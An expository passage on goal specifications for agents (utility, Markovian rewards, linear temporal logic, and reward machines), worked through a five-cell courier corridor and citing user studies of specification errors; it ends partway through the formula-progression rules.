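# Temporal logic, finite state machines and programs as goal specifications for rational agents

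## Utility, reward and goals that extend over time

A goal specification is a formal description of what an agent should bring about. Decision theory and economics mostly use utility functions, which assign a number to each possible outcome. A rational agent acts to maximize its expected utility. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical feedback, utility is usually the sum of the rewards from each step.

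Many ordinary goals fit this form badly because they concern the order or timing of events. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. The state of the ward at a single moment doesn't show whether the robot has succeeded. Such goals are temporally extended, meaning that whether an agent fulfils one depends on the sequence of events, not only on the final state. Computer scientists express them in several notations, including formulas of temporal logic, which state which events must happen and in what order; finite state machines, which track progress in a small memory; and programs, which split a task into procedures that call one another. These notations differ in what they can express and in how hard it is to plan for a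 goal written in them or to infer such a goal from behaviour.

### A courier in a corridor

A courier works in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in cell 3 and must collect mail in cell 1, then deliver it in cell 5. At each step it moves left (L) or right (R), and a move into a wall leaves it where it is.

Six moves allow 2⁶ = 64 sequences, and only LLRRRR completes the errand. Cell 1 is two moves from the start and cell 5 is four moves from cell 1, so reaching both in order takes all six moves. The first two must be L and the last four must be R.

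An agent's history is the full sequence of states and actions it passes through (other authors write trajectory, trace or run). For LLRRRR, the cells in the history are 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Event labels, which are statements that are true or false at each step, help describe a goal without listing cells. *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (2021) uses a labelling function, which maps each state to the set of labels true in it. The errand needs only two labels, "mail", which is true in cell 1, and "office", which is true in cell 5. The goal is then "mail at some step, and office at a later one", which would also work for a longer corridor.

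### Three things called utility

In its first sense, utility is a value assigned to final outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by each outcome's probability given the act. In its example, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry without one has 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes would be ranked the same way, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. So the sizes of the differences between utilities matter as well as the ranking. Multiplying all the utilities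 by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change which act has the higher expected utility.

Suppose the courier's outcome is the cell in which it finishes. Then LLRRRR and RRRRRR have the same utility because both end in cell 5, even though the second delivers nothing. We could fix this by making the outcome "in cell 5 with the mail delivered", since expected utility theory allows an outcome to describe as much as we like, up to everything that happened. But someone then has to decide which parts of the past to include, and that decision is most of the work of specifying a goal about order and timing.

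The second sense is a discounted sum of rewards. It belongs to the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly under uncertainty. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1. "Markov" means that transitions depend on the current state and action alone. A Markovian reward obeys the same restriction: it is a number for the current transition, whatever happened before. The utility of a history is then

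R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as the same reward now. A policy is a rule that maps the history so far to the agent's next action, or to a probability for each action. Its value is the expectation of the sum above, and an optimal policy has the highest value any policy can reach.

Many authors use discounting simply because it keeps an infinite sum finite. A more principled argument is a theorem, stated in lecture slides from Tulane University, that stationary preferences allow only two kinds of utility, the plain sum and the discounted sum. Preferences are stationary if adding the same beginning to two sequences never changes which one is better. Someone who cares only about completing the errand does not have stationary preferences. They prefer the walk 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to the walk 3, 4, 5 because only the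 longer one collects the mail. But if the cells 1, 2 are added to the start of both walks, both complete the errand and neither is better.

Utility in the third sense assigns a value to each whole history and can take any form. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it as far more general than a sum of rewards, since it can capture preferences that extend over time, such as the wish to keep a promise. For the courier, one can give utility 1 to every history that completes the errand and 0 to the rest.

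Discussions of "utility maximisers" often shift between these senses. *Values*, a short online text on agent foundations, uses the first sense, in which a utility function takes a state of the world as input. Most of reinforcement learning assumes the second. The claim that any behaviour maximises some utility function is trivially true in the third sense, because the function can assign 1 to the history that actually occurred and 0 to all others.

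### Why no reward on the five cells is enough

The case against a Markovian reward for the errand rests on the basic theorem that a discounted, infinite-horizon MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. Stationary means that the action depends only on the current state, and deterministic means that it is not chosen at random. Jamieson, in lectures at the University of Washington, calls the result surprising because no policy does better, even one that uses the full history or randomises. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2025) give a machine-checked proof in *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*.

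With the theorem in hand, the argument for the corridor takes four steps.

1. Choose any Markovian reward on the cells and moves, and any discount factor, and let the courier walk for ever. Some optimal policy is stationary and deterministic.
2. In cell 3 that policy makes the same move on every visit.
3. If the move is L, the courier never enters cell 4, because the only way into cell 4 from the left is a step right from cell 3. It never reaches cell 5.
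4. If the move is R, the courier never enters cell 2, for the mirror-image reason. It never reaches cell 1.

Either way, some optimal policy misses one end of the corridor, so no Markovian reward ensures that every optimal policy completes the errand. All 2⁵ = 32 stationary deterministic policies for the corridor fail to complete it.

No reward makes the useful policy, which starts LLRRRR, score higher than all the useless ones. A reward of zero everywhere makes that policy optimal, but it makes every other policy optimal too, so the courier has no reason to prefer it.

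The proof of the theorem in RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a chapter of an online course, starts from the discounted number of times that a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its reward, so two policies with the same counts have the same value under every Markovian reward. For any policy and starting point, there is a memoryless policy with the same counts. It takes each action in a state with a probability equal to that action's share of the original policy's discounted visits to the state.

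For example, suppose a courier walks LLRRRR and then keeps pressing R against the wall, with γ = 0.9. It leaves cell 3 leftwards at step 0, which has weight 1, and rightwards at step 4, which has weight 0.9⁴ = 0.656. The memoryless imitator therefore goes left from cell 3 with probability 1/1.656, or about 0.60. By the same calculation, it goes left from cell 2 with probability 0.55. In the other three cells it always goes right. Since it never turns back from cell 4, it completes the errand only if it reaches cell 1 before cell 4, which happens in about 46% of runs. The courier always completes the errand, yet both have exactly the same expected discounted sum of rewards, whatever rewards are assigned to the cells and moves.

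The theorem needs the infinite horizon, because with a deadline the best move can depend on how many steps remain. Suppose the courier has exactly six moves and no discounting. Its reward is 1 for each step from cell 1 to cell 2, 2 for each step from cell 4 to cell 5, and −10 for any move made from cell 5. LLRRRR earns 3 and every other sequence earns at most 2, so a Markovian reward does make the errand the only optimal sequence here. The optimal policy depends on the time, because it goes left in cell 3 on the first move and right in cell 3 on the fifth. Jamieson notes that including the time in the state makes the problem stationary again. For the corridor, that gives 5 × 6 = 30 pairs of cell and step, so the clock is also a form of memory, but a rather wasteful one that is tied to a single deadline.

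### One remembered bit

The courier has to remember whether it has been in cell 1. A bit that starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 on the first visit there records this, and the state becomes the pair of cell and bit. There are ten such pairs, but cell 1 with the bit at 0 never occurs. A reward of 1 for every move that ends in cell 5 with the bit at 1, and 0 for all other moves, is Markovian on these pairs.

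The courier does best by reaching cell 5 with the mail as early as possible and staying there. LLRRRR followed by R for ever earns γ⁵ + γ⁶ + … = γ⁵/(1 − γ), which is 5.90 for γ = 0.9. One wasted move on the way lowers this to 5.31, so every optimal policy begins with LLRRRR. The policy is stationary again, and it can go left in cell 3 when the bit is 0 and right when the bit is 1 because those are now two different states.

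Thiébaux and colleagues give general conditions under which an ordinary MDP with more states is equivalent to a decision process whose reward depends on the states passed through so far. Each state of the enlarged MDP must stand for one original state plus some information about the past. Actions must have the same probabilities as in the original process, and the rewards must match at every step of every feasible history. Any policy for the enlarged MDP then translates into a policy for the original process with the same value, so solving the MDP also solves the original process. Their smallest example has two states and gives a reward only on the first visit to one of them. The equivalent MDP has four states.

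They also report that constructing the enlarged MDP by hand can be very difficult, and that its size affects how well many solution methods work. With too little memory the model represents the wrong goal, and with too much it contains needless distinctions. One bit is clearly right for the courier, but the right memory is harder to work out for the care robot, which has to keep track of pills, rounds and unanswered requests. Goals like the care robot's make it worth having a systematic notation for the memory, such as a finite state machine. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove more general limits on what a Markovian reward can express.

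### The price of a utility function over histories

At the opposite extreme, one can leave the state alone and encode the whole goal in the utility function. Suppose the courier makes 20 moves. Its start is fixed and its moves never misfire, so the moves determine the history, and there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories. A utility function that gives 1 to each history that visits cell 1 and later cell 5, and 0 to the rest, expresses the errand exactly. Written as a table, it has one entry per history, and 337,989 of the entries are 1. Each additional move doubles the size of the table. If the courier can keep moving without limit, no table can list every history, because, as *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) points out, there are infinitely many.

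The number of possible goals grows even faster. A yes-or-no goal specifies which histories count as success. With six moves there are 64 histories, so there are 2⁶⁴ such goals, about 18 billion billion. The errand is the goal that only LLRRRR satisfies. With 20 moves there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 goals. *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior* (2023) describes this growth as double-exponential in episode length and notes that people commonly use domain knowledge to pick out the few facts about the past that matter.

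This freedom makes it harder to learn a goal by watching behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible utility function explains the purchases by a taste for apples, while a degenerate one gives utility 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. Without some restriction on the form of the function, an observer cannot tell from the purchases which is correct. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about any agent. Its behaviour is always consistent with a utility function that rates its actual history above all others, but such a function does not help predict what the agent would do next.

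The errand itself takes one line to state, but the format requires a million entries because it assumes nothing about the goal. A short rule that computes the same 0 or 1 from a history is also a utility function over histories, and it is far more useful because it applies to histories of any length. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that any practical replacement for reward and utility functions must be compact, and they name temporal logics and reward machines (finite state machines that give out rewards) among the promising candidates.

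### Terms for computational cost

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the size n of its description. Polynomial time means that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n; for n² and n = 20 that is 400 steps. Exponential time means growth like 2ⁿ, or 1,048,576 steps at n = 20, and double exponential time means growth like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which at n = 20 is a number with 315,653 digits. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers expect that none exists. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a utility function that rates road networks by whether they allow a sufficiently cheap round trip, and just computing its value is NP-hard. PSPACE is the class of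 problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and the known methods for the hardest of them need exponential time. For an undecidable problem, no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, even with unlimited time. These time and memory limits depend on what n counts. Planning in an MDP with a Markovian reward takes time polynomial in the number of states and actions and in 1/(1 − γ), according to RL Theory, whereas trying every stationary deterministic policy takes exponential time. But an environment with 20 on-off features has 2²⁰ states, so a method that is polynomial in the states can still be exponential in the features.

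## Goals written as linear temporal logic formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is ordinary true-or-false logic with a few added operators for time. A formula is true or false of a whole history, so one line can state a temporally extended goal. Amir Pnueli proposed the logic in 1977 for verifying computer programs, and engineers use it there to state requirements such as "the program eventually answers every request". In the 1990s Bacchus and Kabanza used it in automated planning. According to Bauer and Haslum's *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, a formula in planning can state what the user wants or steer the search towards promising action sequences. Designers of agent programming languages and researchers in reinforcement learning also adopted LTL. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write three classic control problems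 in LTL. Balancing a pole on a cart becomes "always up", driving a car up a mountain becomes "eventually at the goal", and swinging up a pendulum becomes "eventually always up".

### Syntax and truth conditions

The simplest formulas are event labels such as "mail" and "office". The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or) combine formulas, and φ → ψ (if φ then ψ) is short for ¬φ ∨ ψ. LTL adds the operators X (next), U (until), F (eventually) and G (always). A formula has a truth value at every step of a history, counting from step 0:

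- A label is true at step i if it holds in the state at step i.
- X φ is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at step i if ψ is true at some step k ≥ i and φ is true at every step from i to k − 1.
- F φ is true at step i if φ is true at some step k ≥ i.
- G φ is true at step i if φ is true at every step k ≥ i.

A formula is true of a history if it is true at step 0. The present counts as part of the future, so F φ is true if φ is true now. X and U are the only temporal operators needed, because F φ is equivalent to "true U φ" and G φ is equivalent to ¬F ¬φ.

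The "until" operator is stricter than the English word, since φ U ψ is false if ψ never happens. A variant called weak until, φ W ψ, is also true if φ stays true forever and ψ never happens.

The courier's errand is F(mail ∧ F office). To evaluate it, we work outwards from the innermost part. T marks the steps at which each part is true on LLRRRR:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
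| Cell | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| mail | | | T | | | | |
| office | | | | | | | T |
| F office | T | T | T | T | T | T | T |
| mail ∧ F office | | | T | | | | |
| F(mail ∧ F office) | T | T | T | | | | |

The last row has a T at step 0, so the formula is true of this history. On RRLLLL the courier visits the same two ends in the wrong order:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
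| Cell | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| mail | | | | | | | T |
| office | | | T | | | | |
| F office | T | T | T | | | | |
| mail ∧ F office | | | | | | | |
| F(mail ∧ F office) | | | | | | | |

By the time the courier reaches the mail, no visit to the office remains, so the formula is false.

A planner can do the same job as the history unfolds. Bacchus and Kabanza's method, formula progression, rewrites the goal after each step into what remains to be achieved. On LLRRRR the goal stays F(mail ∧ F office) until the courier reaches cell 1, then shrinks to F office, and becomes "true" in cell 5. The rewritten formula holds the same information as the single bit that the courier had to remember earlier.

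### Common goal patterns

A few formula shapes recur across the literature. *Generalized Planning with Loops under Strong Fairness Constraints*, by De Giacomo, Patrizi and Sardina, lists most of those below, which it takes from program verification.

| Pattern | Formula | Meaning for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | F(mail ∧ F office) | Visit cell 1 and later cell 5 |
| Avoidance | G ¬office | Never enter cell 5 |
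| Patrol | G F mail ∧ G F office | Keep returning to both ends for ever |
| Response | G(mail → F office) | Follow every visit to cell 1 with a visit to cell 5 |
| Eventual stability | F G office | From some step on, stay in cell 5 |

The order of the operators matters. A courier that forever walks back and forth between the ends satisfies G F office, because it will always visit the office again, but it does not satisfy F G office.

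Agent programming languages used to offer mainly achievement goals, such as "reach a state in which the meeting is in everyone's diary". In *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011) argue that such goals are not enough for a personal assistant program, because diaries change after a meeting is booked. They write the goal as F(scheduled ∧ (available U occurs)), meaning that at some point the meeting is scheduled and the participants then stay available until it takes place. Their method breaks such a formula into goals that existing languages support. The assistant first adopts the goal of reaching a state in which the meeting is scheduled and everyone is available, then the goal of keeping everyone available until the meeting.

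Dastani and colleagues also give the example of a rule against booking travel before someone approves the budget, which they write as ¬bookTravel U budgetApproved. With the strict "until", this formula is false if nobody ever approves the budget, even if the assistant never books anything. They note that approval may be outside the agent's control. Weak until, which doesn't require approval to ever happen, would fit the rule better.

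### Histories that end and histories that don't

LTL formulas are evaluated over infinite histories, but a plan of six moves produces only seven states. Planners therefore need a convention for what follows the last state. Since Bacchus and Kabanza, the most common has been to repeat the last state forever, which agrees with the usual planning assumption that only the agent's actions change the world. The alternative is LTLf, the version of LTL for finite histories. It has the same syntax, but F, G and U range only over the steps that exist, and X φ is true only if there is a next step and φ is true there.

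Bauer and Haslum prove that the two conventions agree on every formula without X, so the choice between them doesn't affect the errand. But at the end of LLRRRR, X office is false in LTLf, because there is no next step, and true under the repeating convention, because the courier is still in cell 5. All of LTL's equivalences hold under the repeating convention, but some fail in LTLf. For example, ¬X office and X ¬office always have the same truth value on an infinite history, but at the last step of a finite history in LTLf, ¬X office is true and X ¬office is false.

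Neither convention works for a patrol. On a finite history, G F mail is true exactly when the courier ends at the mail, because no steps follow the last one. F G mail means the same there, although the two differ on infinite histories. The patrol goal G F mail ∧ G F office would thus require the courier to finish in cell 1 and cell 5 at once, which no finite plan can do. Bauer and Haslum show that users can run into this problem even in PDDL3, a planning language that permits only a small part of LTL. A user can require that p eventually follows every ¬p and that ¬p eventually follows every p, which only a plan with an endless loop could satisfy.

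For tasks that end, a finite history makes formulas shorter. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, gives the example of a philosopher who must eat her ice cream before it melts if she wants to eat it. If the history ends when the ice cream melts, G(wants → F eats) is enough. In LTL the formula needs an extra label, "melted", and clauses stating that the ice cream starts out unmelted, melts at some point and stays melted.

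### What a finite beginning can settle

Even when a history is infinite, its beginning may already decide whether a formula is true. After LLRRRR the errand is complete, whatever the courier does next. After RRLLLL the matter is still open, since the courier could turn round and walk to the office. Yang and colleagues use a classification by Manna and Pnueli that rests on this difference:

- A guarantee formula is one for which every history that satisfies it has a finite beginning that already settles the matter. The errand, F(mail ∧ F office), is an example.
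- A safety formula is one for which every history that violates it has a finite beginning that already settles the matter. For G ¬office, that is any beginning that enters cell 5.
- A finitary formula has a fixed number of steps after which the answer is known for every history. "Complete the errand within six moves" is finitary.

The finitary formulas are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee formulas. The patrol, response and eventual stability patterns fall outside all three classes. Whatever the courier has done so far, it can still satisfy or violate any one of them, so someone who watches for a finite time can never be certain of the outcome. For instance, the courier can always violate the response pattern by walking to cell 1 and staying there, or satisfy it by walking to cell 5 and staying there. For agents that learn by trial and error, only finitary formulas permit a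 standard guarantee on what the agent will learn.

### A formula as a utility function

A formula φ defines a utility function over histories that gives 1 to each history of which φ is true and 0 to every other. Its expected value under a policy is

1 × P(φ is true) + 0 × P(φ is false) = P(φ is true).

The satisfaction probability of a policy is the chance that it produces a history that makes the formula true. An agent with an LTL goal maximises this probability. For the courier, the one-line formula F(mail ∧ F office) replaces the million-entry table.

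This utility function also distinguishes the courier that walks LLRRRR from its memoryless imitator, which no Markovian reward on the five cells can do. The courier completes the errand with probability 1, and the imitator with probability about 0.46. However, an optimal policy for an LTL goal generally has to remember part of the history, as Yang and colleagues point out.

### Joining goals with "and"

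The formula φ ∧ ψ is true of exactly the histories that satisfy both φ and ψ, so a designer can add requirements one at a time. The errand formula alone permits RRLLLLRRRR, in which the courier first visits the office empty-handed. Adding ¬office U mail rules out that detour and still permits LLRRRR. A designer using rewards would have to choose a penalty for the detour and check that it was large enough.

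Two goals that an agent can achieve separately may be impossible to achieve together. F G mail requires the courier to eventually stay in cell 1 forever, and F G office requires the same for cell 5. The courier can satisfy the first with probability 1 by always pressing L, and the second by always pressing R. Every policy satisfies the conjunction F G mail ∧ F G office with probability 0, so the combined goal gives the courier no reason to prefer one policy to another. A courier that earned a reward of 1 for each move ending in cell 1 or cell 5 would instead walk to one end and stay there.

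Bauer and Haslum recommend checking before planning whether any history could satisfy a goal formula. Their check uses only the formula, so it does not depend on the size of the planning problem, but it would not detect this conflict. Logically, a history in which "mail" and "office" are both always true would satisfy both goals, and only the layout of the corridor rules it out. The designer would have to add that the two are never true together, G ¬(mail ∧ office), before the check could find the contradiction. Dastani and colleagues list consistency among the properties an agent's goals should have, but their framework does not cover interactions between goals.

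### Satisfied for the wrong reason

A courier that never goes near cell 1 satisfies the response goal G(mail → F office), even though the goal looks like a reasonable instruction to deliver whatever the courier picks up. Since mail → F office is short for ¬mail ∨ F office, it is true at every step where the courier is not at the mail. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

The problem gets worse when actions can fail. Suppose a courier carrying mail has a 1% chance of getting stuck before it reaches the office. Collecting mail then satisfies the goal with probability at most 0.99, while avoiding it satisfies the goal with probability 1, so a courier that maximises this probability will avoid the mail. Adding F mail to the goal rules out this solution, because the courier then has to visit cell 1 at least once.

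Bauer and Haslum's example goals for a bank of lifts have the same problem. One formula forbids a lift to leave a VIP waiting while it picks up an ordinary passenger from the same floor. Another requires that passengers going up travel only upwards after boarding. Lifts that pick up nobody satisfy both, so the separate goal of serving every passenger is essential.

Designers often use an implication to state what they assume about the environment. De Giacomo and colleagues discuss a slot machine on which anyone who plays infinitely often wins infinitely often. They write this as G F play → G F win, and note that a buggy electronic machine might not obey it. When engineers generate a controller automatically from a formula, the formula usually has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the requirement holds". A controller whose actions can make an assumption false can satisfy this formula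 without meeting the requirement.

### Delay and counting

The operator F sets no deadline. A courier that paces between cells 3 and 4 for a million steps before running the errand has utility 1, just like one that walks LLRRRR straight away. However long the courier has delayed, it can still satisfy the formula by running the errand. It violates the formula if it puts off the errand for ever.

Nested X operators can express a deadline. In Bauer and Haslum's translation, PDDL3's constraint that α occurs within two steps becomes α ∨ X α ∨ X X α. For the errand within six moves, the formula lists the 21 pairs of steps i < j ≤ 6 and requires "mail" at step i and "office" at step j for at least one pair. If each move fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the courier where it was, the courier's highest probability of satisfying this formula is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. With eight moves the probability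 rises to 0.96, and without a deadline it is 1. A courier with eight moves gains nothing by finishing in six. Graded versions of the logic address this by giving partial or discounted credit.

Some goals cannot be expressed in LTL. The standard example is "p is true at every even step", with the odd steps left free. The obvious formula, p ∧ G(p → X X p), is too strong, because if p happens to be true at step 1, it must also be true at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on.

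Pierre Wolper proved that no linear temporal logic formula expresses the goal that p be true at every even step. His proof uses histories in which p is false only at step i, counting from 0. The goal is met if i is odd and missed if i is even. F, G and U cannot be used to count identical steps, and each X looks only one step ahead, so a formula with n occurrences of X has the same truth value for all such histories with i greater than n. These include the histories with i = n + 1 and i = n + 2, but only one of those two meets the goal.

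LTL can express some periodic goals. One is "Give a pill at steps 0, 8, 16 and so on, and at no other step", because each pill marks the start of the next eight-step count. The formula requires a pill at step 0 and, after each pill, seven steps without one and then another pill. If the nurse may also give pills at other steps, a pill no longer reliably marks the start of a count, and LTL cannot express the schedule. A device with eight memory states can still keep track of it.

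### Do people write and read formulas correctly?

A planner follows the formula it receives, even if it doesn't match what its writer meant. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began studying such mismatches after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and nobody noticed, though some of the audience knew LTL. They surveyed 90 students on a university logic course, who wrote and answered questions for one another, and kept the questions that exposed the most misunderstandings. They then put these questions to 57 students from the next run of the course, 29 researchers who already knew LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The participants translated English into formulas, translated formulas into English, and judged whether a formula was true of a given history.

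The follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested LTLf on two groups of students and on people connected with a research symposium about the logic. It also tested ordinary LTL on novices from an embedded systems course, before and after a lecture on it. Between them, the two projects found these error rates:

| Participants | Project | Wrong when writing formulas | Wrong when reading formulas |
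|---|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 2022 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 2022 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 logic students | 2022 | 47% | 24% |
| 22 students, LTLf | Follow-up | 21% | 16% |
| 18 students, LTLf | Follow-up | 25% | 16% |
| 24 symposium respondents, LTLf | Follow-up | 34% | 20% |
| 31 novices before the lecture | Follow-up | 66% | 48% |
| 24 novices after the lecture | Follow-up | 63% | 39% |

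Every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them, and specifying a goal requires writing them. The percentages probably overstate the error rate in everyday work, because the 2022 project deliberately kept questions that caused trouble and the follow-up reused many of them. Some of the "wrong" formulas also matched a reasonable interpretation of the English that the researchers had not intended. The groups answered different sets of questions, so the table cannot show that symposium respondents know less than students.

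In the 2022 project, the most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out a G. For the courier, an example would be writing mail → F office instead of G(mail → F office). Without the G, the formula applies only to step 0. The courier starts in cell 3, where "mail" is false, so the formula is true whatever the courier does. A frequent mistake in reading formulas was to misunderstand "until". Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who reasoned aloud thought that φ U ψ could be true without ψ ever happening.

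An error that is harder to spot can occur in translating "The blue light turns on exactly once", an example from *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Nelson and colleagues, 2025). The correct formula is ¬blue U (blue ∧ X G ¬blue), which keeps the light off before and after its single flash. It is easy to write F(blue ∧ X G ¬blue) instead, but this means only that there is a last step at which the light is on, and it could have flashed many times before.

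Someone checking a specification has to consider every history that the formula permits, not just read the formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people do this with 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. They used signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL whose operators carry time windows. Each participant saw 30 set-ups of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with a specification for the blue team, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

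The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and more often than not they were right about valid specifications and wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Writing the specification in English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference, which suggests that the symbols were not the main obstacle. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed people could interpret such specifications, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

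Reward functions may be no easier. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared them directly with goals in *Goals vs. Rewards*, where goals were lists of facts that should be true at the end, not LTL formulas. Fifteen people without AI expertise watched videos of a robot or a self-driving car in three simple tasks, and specified both a goal and a table of rewards that would produce the behaviour in each. They got 18% of the goals and 47% of the rewards right. Another fifteen people saw a specification and chose which of three videos matched it, and they were correct 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. Participants still preferred goals. Of those who wrote specifications, 87% found goals easier, and rewards took them about 80% longer.

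The most frequent mistake behind the low score for goals was to include a fact that was true only in the middle of the video, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot later puts it down. When Rani and colleagues repeated the test on five people with videos that showed which facts became false, accuracy rose to 73% for goals and 67% for rewards. In another variant, fifteen people scored facts alone instead of pairs of facts and actions, and accuracy was 67% for both methods. These samples are too small to establish that the two methods are equally easy, and every task was deterministic and had only six or seven facts. People who made the mistake were trying to describe a sequence in a notation that could express only its last state, whereas the formula F(holding ∧ F delivered) would have let them describe the whole sequence.

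## Goals written as finite state machines

A finite state machine keeps a small memory of the past and updates it after each event. Rewriting the courier's goal step by step was similar, because the unmet part of F(mail ∧ F office) changed only twice. A machine represents each of those stages as an explicit memory state. It can also attach a reward to each stage, which a true-or-false formula cannot do.

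### The courier's machine

The simplest such device is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). It has five parts:

- a finite set of memory states
- a set of possible inputs, where each input is the set of event labels true at one step
- an initial memory state
- a transition function, which gives the next memory state for each combination of memory state and input
- a set of accepting states

The automaton starts in the initial state and reads one input per step. It accepts a finite history if it ends in an accepting state. "Deterministic" means that the memory state and the input together determine the next state.

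The courier's automaton has three memory states and reads the labels of the cell in which each move ends:

| Memory state | No label | "mail" | "office" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mail (initial) | No mail | Carrying | No mail |
| Carrying | Carrying | Carrying | Delivered |
| Delivered (accepting) | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |

A complete table would also have a column for "mail" and "office" both being true, but that never happens in the corridor. On LLRRRR the automaton switches to "carrying" at the second move and to "delivered" at the sixth, so it accepts. On RRLLLL the early visit to the office doesn't change the state, and the automaton ends in "carrying", so it rejects.

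### Adding rewards

An automaton only accepts or rejects its input. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2018) introduced reward machines, which also return rewards. At each step, a reward machine in memory state u reads the set σ of true labels, moves to state δᵤ(u, σ) and returns a reward. In a simple reward machine, this reward is a number δᵣ(u, σ). In the general form, each memory state supplies a Markovian reward function, so the reward can also depend on details of the transition, such as how much force a robot applied. Definitions vary slightly; *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), for example, includes one accepting and one rejecting state in every machine.

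The courier's reward machine is the automaton above with a reward of 1 for the switch from "carrying" to "delivered" and 0 for everything else.

A machine can also give rewards repeatedly. In one of the 2018 examples, an agent patrols four locations, A to D. The machine's four memory states form a ring, and it gives a reward of 1 each time the agent reaches D after visiting A, B and C in order. An agent that patrols faster collects more reward, whereas fast and slow agents equally satisfy a formula that requires an endless patrol.

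### The product of corridor and machine

The reward is Markovian on pairs of a cell and a memory state, though not on the five cells alone. The product is the MDP whose states are these pairs. If an action a takes the environment from s to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), then it takes the product from (s, u) to (s′, u′) with the same probability, where u′ is the memory state the machine enters on reading the labels of that transition. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) note in *Reward Machines* that the product preserves the value of every policy, as the enlarged MDPs of Thiébaux and colleagues do.

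The courier's product has 5 × 3 = 15 pairs. With γ = 0.9, we can calculate their values backwards from the delivery. A courier in cell 4 with mail earns 1 on its next move, so that pair is worth 1. Cell 3 with mail is one move further away and is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Continuing in this way gives the value of each pair under the best policy:

| Memory state | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Best move |
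|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mail | never occurs | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 | L |
| Carrying | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | never occurs | R |
| Delivered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | either |

In cell 3 without mail, going left is worth 0.9 × 0.66 = 0.59 and going right 0.9 × 0.53 = 0.48. In cell 3 with mail, going right is worth 0.9 and going left 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, so the best move in cell 3 depends on the memory state. The earlier product with a single remembered bit had ten pairs and rewarded the courier for every move that ended in the office after the delivery. With the third memory state, the machine rewards the courier only once.

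### From a formula to a machine

Nobody has to draw such a machine by hand if the goal already exists as a formula. Formula progression, which rewrites the goal after each step, also produces the machine. Each different formula that can remain becomes a memory state. The rewriting rules are:

- A label becomes "true" if it holds at the current step and "false" if it doesn't.
- ¬, ∧ and ∨ stay in place while the rules apply to their parts.
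- X φ becomes φ.
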